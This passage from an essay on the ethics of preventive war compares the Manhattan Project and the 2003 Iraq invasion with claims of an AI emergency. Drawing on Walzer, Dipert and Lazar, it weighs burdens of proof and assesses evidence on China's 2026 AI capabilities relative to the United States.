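In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says he thought many of the others stayed simply because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

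The government had also found new purposes for Alsos and the bomb. One of Groves's senior officers had expected Alsos to close once it had established how far Germany's bomb program had progressed. Instead Washington enlarged it, and it spent 1945 keeping German uranium and physicists away from the Soviet Union. The United States dropped the bomb on Japan, which American intelligence had never considered a serious atomic threat.

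A new purpose for a weapons program, even a good one, needs its own justification, and evidence about Germany could not justify bombing Hiroshima. By late 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and nobody in authority wanted to make the decision to stop it. A government that starts an extraordinary program out of fear of a rival would do well to say at the outset what discovery would end it. The commission that asked Congress for a new Manhattan Project in 2024 set no such condition.

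### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program, and could have a bomb within the decade. They relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which might have been for enriching uranium, and on a defector code-named Curveball, who described germ laboratories on trucks. They also had reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. President Bush said that Americans could not wait for "the smoking gun" that "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud".

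Governments had reason to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used poison gas against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear program much larger than foreign governments had realised. Iraq then obstructed the inspectors for years and never fully met its legal duty to account for its old weapons.

United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. They thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets, and they had found that the documents about Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors,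 said he needed months more, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the evidence justified and had gone to war before peaceful options ran out.

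These findings support Walzer's view that containment was working. He thinks the best argument for invading was that such an expensive system could not last. The Survey Group gave this argument some support when it found that Saddam hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions ended. But he had no program in 2003, and the United States could have tried to get more help with containment before giving it up.

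### Justified by the facts or by the evidence

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, complains that writers on war ask whether a threat is real but neglect whether anyone could reasonably believe in it. He proposes four factual conditions for a preventive war: the threat to the nation must be substantial, the attack must be coming, it must be unjust, and waiting must seriously increase the risk. A fifth condition requires the government to have strong evidence for each of these. If it has this evidence, its decision to fight is right, but the war itself is justified only if the four conditions are also true.

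The philosopher Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* makes a similar distinction between objectively and subjectively permissible killing. The attacks on the Norwegian plant show why both ideas are useful. All of them came after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. The people who ordered them could not have known that and had good reason to act, so we should not think badly of them. But the attacks averted nothing, and the Allies owed the families of the Norwegians killed on the ferry at least an honest account.

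Dipert thinks preventive war can be justified. He imagines a violent neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again and has just taken delivery of a mortar. If the police won't come, he thinks you may strike first, even if you don't know when the attack will happen. He adds that surveillance has improved, so a government today may have better evidence of a future attack than earlier governments had of past attacks, which they learned about by messenger or telegram. He also argues that a state that promised never to strike first might encourage its enemies to prepare undisturbed. These are fair points, but satellites are much better at finding missiles than at revealing what a government will do with them.

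Dipert separates claims about Iraq's weapons that politicians had treated as one. He thinks it was highly rational to believe Iraq had chemical weapons, even though it did not, but he doubts that chemical weapons were dangerous enough to justify the war. Nuclear weapons would have been, but the evidence for them was almost certainly insufficient. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" made it easy to combine the good evidence for chemical weapons with the limited evidence for nuclear weapons.

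The same thing can happen with AI. The evidence that better AI helps a country's hackers and its economy is strong, but the evidence that it would let one country rule another is much weaker. Someone who speaks only of "losing the AI race" can use evidence for the first claim to support the second.

The fear of Germany was reasonable largely because Germany's intentions were clear. By 1942 it was at war with the United States and had conquered much of Europe, so the only question was whether it could build the bomb. The Allies also had no way of finding out what was happening inside Germany. Their main response was to build their own bomb, which would have required only money and effort if they had used it purely to deter, as Rotblat hoped. In 2003 the United States could have learned more about Iraq's weapons by waiting a few months for the inspectors. It went to war instead, and well over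 100,000 civilians died violently in the invasion and the years of fighting that followed.

### How the burden of proof should move

Berg was ordered to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. If he had been told to shoot unless he became convinced that Germany was not close, he might have killed Heisenberg just because he couldn't understand his lecture. In 2003 the Bush administration put the burden on Iraq to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction. This was legally defensible, because Iraq had agreed after its defeat in 1991 to disclose those weapons. But a government can break a promise to keep good records without being a danger to anybody, and the people who would die in the war had not made that promise.

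The strength of evidence needed depends on what one means to do. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they imprison someone, but much less before they award damages. This suggests that the burden of proof rises with the harm to be done. Yet people also take precautions against unlikely disasters, which suggests that the burden falls as the danger grows. A simple calculation can account for both. Suppose an act would kill 10,000 innocent people and certainly avert a danger to 10 million. Someone who only counts lives will act if the chance that the danger is real is above 10,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.1 percent. If the act would kill 100,000, the chance must be above 1 percent. If the danger threatens a billion people, the threshold for killing 10,000 falls to 0.001 percent.

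This has the same weakness as the standard of sufficient risk, because nothing stops the required chance from falling towards zero. Walzer describes the choice in 1940 as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". If an evil is truly immeasurable, any chance of it outweighs any crime. Vice President Cheney came close to this reasoning when, according to Huntsman, he held that even a 1 percent chance that Pakistan was helping al-Qaeda to build a weapon of mass destruction called for the same response as a certainty. Walzer avoids this result because he requires the danger to be close as well as terrible, and requires that there be no other way of fighting and winning.

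In Dipert's rough formula, the case for a preventive war grows with the probability of an attack multiplied by the harm it would do and the danger of waiting. Each of the three must also pass a minimum. A graver threat lowers the proof required, but an attack that is only "somewhat likely" is never enough to justify war.

*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers whether people should kill only when sure beyond reasonable doubt that killing is permissible, and finds insurmountable obstacles to any such threshold. One familiar difficulty is that a 95 percent threshold would treat 94 and 96 percent confidence as completely different, whatever the stakes. Lazar thinks it more promising to build moral rights into decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In one simple version, the decision-maker counts killing an innocent person as many times worse than failing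 to save one, then weighs each outcome by its probability.

This approach makes bombing a city very hard to justify. In another paper, on risky killing, Lazar argues that how wrong a killing is depends partly on the probability that the victim has done nothing to become liable to attack. A soldier who shoots a man he thinks is planting a bomb may be wrong about him. Someone who bombs a city knows that many of the people who die, including all the children, will be innocent, and is uncertain only about the benefit.

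### Looking for contrary evidence, and letting others check

Both Walzer and Dipert expect leaders to try hard to find out the truth. Walzer's gambler must be able to say that he studied the case as closely as he could, took the best advice he could find and looked for alternatives. Dipert requires a reasonable effort to find evidence against one's own view, and an honest record of how often the same sources have been right before. The Americans who sent the Alsos mission to investigate the German bomb met this standard, though rather late, but the governments that cut short the inspections in Iraq did not.

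A duty to investigate a threat can lead to alarm as well as calm. After 1945 the United States dismantled much of the organisation that had investigated Germany. American analysts guessed at Soviet progress with hardly any information, and their consensus was that a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Washington may make the same mistake if it dismisses a rival's AI program because nobody has investigated it properly.

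Other governments can help catch errors. Dipert treats a failure to persuade friendly countries, especially those with their own spies, as strong evidence that the case for war is too weak, though he doesn't think a just war needs the approval of the United Nations Security Council. He thought the opposition of France, Germany and Mexico counted against the invasion of Iraq, but that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably outweighed it.

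That verdict shows a weakness in the test, because allies who agree may all be relying on the same sources. Suppose five intelligence services each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If they work independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. If they all got the story from a single defector, the chance is still one in five. Washington had received much of its information about the germ laboratories from Germany, where Curveball lived, and his German handlers had warned that they could not verify what he said. How much weight agreement deserves therefore depends on whether the allies have checked the claim for themselves.

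Secrecy makes it harder to test the evidence for an emergency claim. The scientists at Los Alamos could not have held an open debate about Germany, and Rotblat could not even tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Much of what governments and companies know about a rival's AI will also be secret, sometimes for good reasons. They could still let people with no stake in the answer examine the evidence in private, and pay some of them to argue against the claim.

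### An invented chain of probabilities

The emergency claim about AI has several steps, each uncertain. The following figures, invented for illustration, show how two people might estimate the chance that a rival's AI destroys a political community. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | A sceptic | An alarmed observer |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives soon | 0.5 | 0.9 |
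| The rival gets it first | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Its lead is decisive | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| It uses its power to destroy the community | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.003, or 0.3% | 0.135, or 13.5% |

The alarmed observer's total is 45 times the sceptic's, though a reasonable person might defend either. The largest part of the difference comes from the last step, what the rival would do with its power, where the alarmed observer's estimate is five times the sceptic's. The smallest part comes from the date of AGI, on which forecasters have spent the most effort.

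A chain like this may give too low a figure because it leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as a rival that comes second and steals the leader's system. It may also give too high a figure, because people tend to overestimate the odds of each step in a vivid story. In 1942 the scientists could have drawn up a similar chain for the German bomb, and their figure would probably have been far too high, because they had no way of knowing that the Germans had stopped trying to build one.

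Someone who decides by expected value, multiplying each outcome by its probability, may act on either figure. In a community of 300 million, a 0.3 percent chance of losing everyone amounts to 900,000 expected deaths, and a 13.5 percent chance to 40.5 million. By that standard, an attack that killed 100,000 foreign civilians and removed the whole danger would be worth it in both cases.

Suppose, in the spirit of Lazar's approach, that killing an innocent person is 100 times worse than failing to save one. The killings in the attack then count as much as failing to save 10 million people, and only the alarmed observer is permitted to order it. If the attack has only a 20 percent chance of working, its expected benefit on the alarmed observer's figures drops to 8.1 million lives, and neither observer is permitted to order it. These results depend heavily on the weight of 100, and nobody knows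 the right weight. They also assume the attack could not make matters worse, for example by starting a nuclear war.

A doctrine of exceptions like Walzer's may forbid the attack whatever the weight, because such a doctrine works only if the exceptions are rare and hard to fake. Almost any government can describe a terrible future and give it a 0.3 percent chance, and so can its rival. Even at 13.5 percent, if many governments in this position attacked, more than 86 percent of them would have killed innocent people to stop something that was never going to happen. Dipert ran computer simulations in which players fought repeatedly and sometimes struck first to prevent an attack. Striking first often did well, but when much more than about 10 percent of the preventive attacks were mistaken, total destruction went up for both sides. That threshold depended on the payoffs he chose, and real wars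 differ from simulations, but the error rate from attacking on a 13.5 percent chance would be far above it.

One reply is that doing nothing is also a gamble. A 13.5 percent chance of ruin is close to the odds in Russian roulette, which no decent government would let its people play. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. A government that waits for overwhelming evidence risks its citizens' lives if the evidence comes too late, and they did not agree to that risk any more than foreign civilians agreed to be bombed.

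This is right, and it strongly supports spending a great deal on defence, intelligence and talks with the rival, even at 0.3 percent. But people buy insurance with their own money, whereas the forbidden measures would kill other people. A government that follows a doctrine of exceptions can also still take every lawful precaution. If those precautions cut the chance of ruin from 13.5 percent to 3 percent, the attack can be credited with removing at most the remaining 3 percent.

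The doctrine is hardest to defend when every lawful precaution has failed and the chance of ruin is still about one in seven. A government that follows it might then lose a country it could have saved. Criminal courts accept a smaller version of this risk whenever they release a defendant who is probably dangerous but whose guilt the prosecution could not prove. Some of those defendants go on to kill, and most people still think the courts are right to require proof.

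## What is known about China's AI program in 2026

In most versions of the emergency claim, the rival is China, which does not lead in AI as of late 2026. Even the state-run China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026), put the country's best models about 3 percent behind American ones. The claim is therefore about a lead that China might gain. How soon that could happen depends on the size of the gap and on Beijing's aims, and outsiders know much more about the gap than about the aims.

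### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capability index. On this index, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government does its own testing of AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, examined a Chinese model released in June. The model's overall abilities were about level with those of a model OpenAI had released the previous December, a gap of roughly six months. In hacking the gap was about four months.

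Both organisations use item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together from the pattern of scores. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of some kind, a model 400 points better should solve about 91 percent of them. The gap in months is the time since the best American model had the score that the Chinese model has now.

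Some estimates of the gap are much smaller. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's 2026 essay for the Asia Society, puts it at "roughly two to three months", down from 12 to 14 months. Graylin doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure. He shows that Chinese models are popular, with four of the six most-used models on one international platform in April, but they also cost about a tenth as much as American ones, which may partly explain their popularity.

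On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. Axios covered the reaction in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 measured K3 on two indexes and got very different results (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

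| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, on an estimate of Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
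| Graylin | 2026 | Not stated | 2 to 3 |

Companies in both countries have released stronger models since July, so even the newest of these figures are a little out of date.

### Why the answers differ

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model works as an agent, and Kimi K3 is very good at both. Epoch's index also accounts for how hard each test is. On a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old American model. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on Epoch's.

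CAISI's results show how an easy test can hide a gap. On a public set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, had placed it between two recent Anthropic models on coding, but CAISI found it well below an older Anthropic model on the private test. Developers can train for a public test, even unintentionally, which is a good reason to be wary of gaps expressed as percentages. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, as Business Today (2026) reports, but no one can convert that figure into months.

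The gap in months between Chinese and American models can be measured back to the older American models that a Chinese model has matched, or forward to the date when Chinese models will match a current American one. Kimi K3 had reached the level of American models from about five months earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would not match it until March 2027, 11 months later. The forward gap is longer than the backward one when the leader is speeding up.

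Unreleased models add more uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and it never became generally available. A comparison of public models would have left it out. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. But most of them compete by giving their models away, so they have less reason to hold a good one back.

The American advantage looks larger when measured in computing power. Chan told Congress that Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Lin Junyang, then the head of Alibaba's model team, said in January that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

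China may already be ahead in some aspects of AI adoption. Chinese open-weight models have passed American ones in total downloads, and Graylin reports that China installs 54 percent of the world's industrial robots. He also writes that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and that they reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If China matched a new American system in seven months and its army approved the Chinese version in three, the Chinese army would have the system in month 10. The American forces would get theirs in month 12 if approval took a year. A country that develops a system first can therefore still be later to use it in its military, although the obvious remedy is to approve models faster.

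### Catching up and overtaking

Part of China's progress comes from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes Chinese developers' growing use of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps a company catch up but can't put it in the lead, because it requires a better model to copy. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of the progress, and points to original methods that American researchers also recognise. That seems right, since Chinese labs have had to invent ways of doing more with fewer chips.

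American researchers who want their companies to slow down for safety need to know how much China's pace depends on the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, what the gap would become if American companies paused. Suppose the gap is seven months and American companies pause for six. If Chinese companies kept their full speed, the gap would shrink to one month. If the lack of new American models and chips halved their speed, it would shrink to four. The claim of a supreme emergency is more plausible if the United States has slowed down alone, which would be its own choice.

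In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures delayed Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Walzer permits forbidden means only when no others remain. These measures were lawful and still having an effect, which counts against the claim of a supreme emergency.

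Export controls may not work for long. Chan thinks that they slow China now but have pushed it to build its own chip industry through what he calls a "Manhattan Project-like program". Domestic chips made up 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas before 2023 the American company Nvidia had at least 90 percent. Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. China has only a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, and it is probably years from regular use.

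### What Beijing wants

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Their "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption by people and businesses by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no target for reaching AGI. Robots are another priority, because they suit a country with so many factories. Chan also said that the army and the security services have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

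Some Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI". The government's language is harder to interpret, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". In October 2025 Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argued that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence consisted of official documents that use this term, and most of them make more sense if it means general-purpose AI.

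Jacob Stokes of CNAS considered four interpretations of China's AGI policy and concluded that it is best understood as "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He also found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, which is the best reason not to treat Chan's account as permanent. Chan testified in April about what Chinese policymakers wanted at the time, and they could change their minds without announcing it.

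Their behaviour in the chip market suggests that they had not changed their minds by the spring of 2026. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China, Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. A government in a desperate race to AGI would probably have bought every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chipmakers, though a patient government might do the same to prepare for a later race.

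Chinese officers have written about AGI in more alarming terms. In January 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, gave a full page to an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, a prominent figure, designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. The article used the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Rong and Hu argued that AGI would speed up science and favour attackers, so that the best defence might be to strike first, and that a weaker side might have no chance to act. They also doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, and urged readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

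This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument, but here the Chinese are the potential victims. The article shows that at least some senior military thinkers take AGI seriously, but not that China has a program to build it. The military press later turned to more practical subjects, such as buying and using DeepSeek's models.

### The talks of May 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed at a meeting in Beijing to set up a channel for talks on AI. Trump said afterward that they had discussed guardrails. In August, CNAS judged that the prospects for diplomacy on AI had improved.

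The United States and China also continued to compete. In September, as Rendall and colleagues record, Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Washington's restrictions on overseas data centres followed in November. This competition does not rule out talks, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while building more of them.

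A Chinese promise about AGI would give little assurance unless others could check it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards began a huge secret program to make them. But in 2026 the two governments had only just begun to talk, so it was too early to say that diplomacy had failed.

### Signs of a hidden lead

The assessment so far is based on what outsiders can see, and China might be closer to a lead than it appears. Four signs would suggest that it is.

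| Sign | How visible it is | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power concentrated in a few projects | Satellites can see large data centres and their power supply | The chips may be serving ordinary customers, and a secret project might rent machines in several countries |
| Secrecy about models and staff | Partly visible, when a company stops releasing models or its researchers stop travelling | Companies also hide things from competitors |
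| A sudden halt in publication | Easy for specialists to notice | The reason may be commercial, and a careful government would let some papers through |
| AI doing much of a laboratory's research | Almost invisible without access to the laboratory | Fast progress may come from copying the leader |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. But American physicists had started holding back their papers in 1940, when their government was spending very little on fission and had no plan to build anything. If Flyorov had noticed the silence then, he would have drawn the same conclusion before it was true. Secrecy can also have motives other than hiding a weapons program. In 2023 OpenAI cited both competition and safety when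 it refused to reveal the size of its GPT-4 model.

By these signs, China was not close to a decisive lead in 2026. Rendall and colleagues do not see in Chinese AI the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese labs publish detailed papers and let anyone download many of their best models. Their computing power is also spread out. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three leading American ones. Having so many developers makes China hard to stop, but it also means that China is not running a single crash program. Beijing could merge the developers, as it does in the AI 2027 story, but outsiders would probably notice.

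Automated research is the most important sign and the hardest to see. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up that company's work, and no outside evaluator is known to have had such access to a Chinese laboratory. Outsiders can look for models that improve faster than their makers' computing power would explain. But scaling01 found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, which could be due to distillation or to the fact that reproducing known advances is easier than making new ones.

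A single sign of a hidden Chinese lead should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a lead is 2 percent, and that the chance of a sudden halt in publication is 60 percent with a lead and 20 percent without one. Seeing a halt would raise the 2 percent to about 6 percent. A second, equally strong sign would raise it to about 16 percent if it were independent of the first. It might not be, since a company that decided to sell its models instead of giving them away would both stop publishing and become more secretive.

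To gain a hidden lead, a Chinese laboratory would also have to overcome the shortage of chips. If it had a tenth of an American competitor's computing power, it would need methods ten times as efficient to draw level. That is possible, and Graylin says that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. But the achievement became widely known because DeepSeek published its methods and gave its model away.

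### Two ways to read the uncertainty

One response is that a country should take precautions against what it doesn't know about a rival's program when it could lose its freedom. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the race is largely an American invention, admits that he has no view into China's defence sector, and public evidence would miss a secret military program. Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which few people could have conceived of before modern medicine.

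However, they are writing about machines that escape human control, and they conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. Precaution applies to every serious danger, including those an American crash program would create. On balance, precaution supports better intelligence about Chinese laboratories, stronger security in American ones, and serious use of the new channel between the two governments.

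The other response is that anyone who claims an emergency has to show that the danger exists, and missing evidence doesn't show that. If ignorance were enough, every closed country would be a permanent supreme emergency for its neighbours, and they would be allowed to do more to it the more secretive it was. This is the better reading of Walzer, whose juror needs overwhelming certainty, but it shows only that nobody has established the claim, and China may still be dangerous.

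Officials may also know more than the public. Graylin, who is sceptical of American policy, allows that they may have intelligence he hasn't seen. But the American government isn't publicly acting as if it has evidence of a hidden Chinese lead. It has been willing to sell China H200 chips, and its president says the United States is ahead.

When Britain faced what Walzer considered an actual and pressing danger, the German army was on the Channel coast. In late 2026 the feared Chinese lead did not exist. Most measurements put China four to eight months behind the United States, and its government had shown no sign of an all-out effort. The imminence condition would be easier to meet if, for example, Beijing merged its leading AI companies, gave them most of the country's chips and stopped them from publishing their research, and Chinese models then began to beat American ones on tests that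 nobody could train for. Even then, anyone claiming a supreme emergency would have to show that China could turn its lead into power over others before they could respond.
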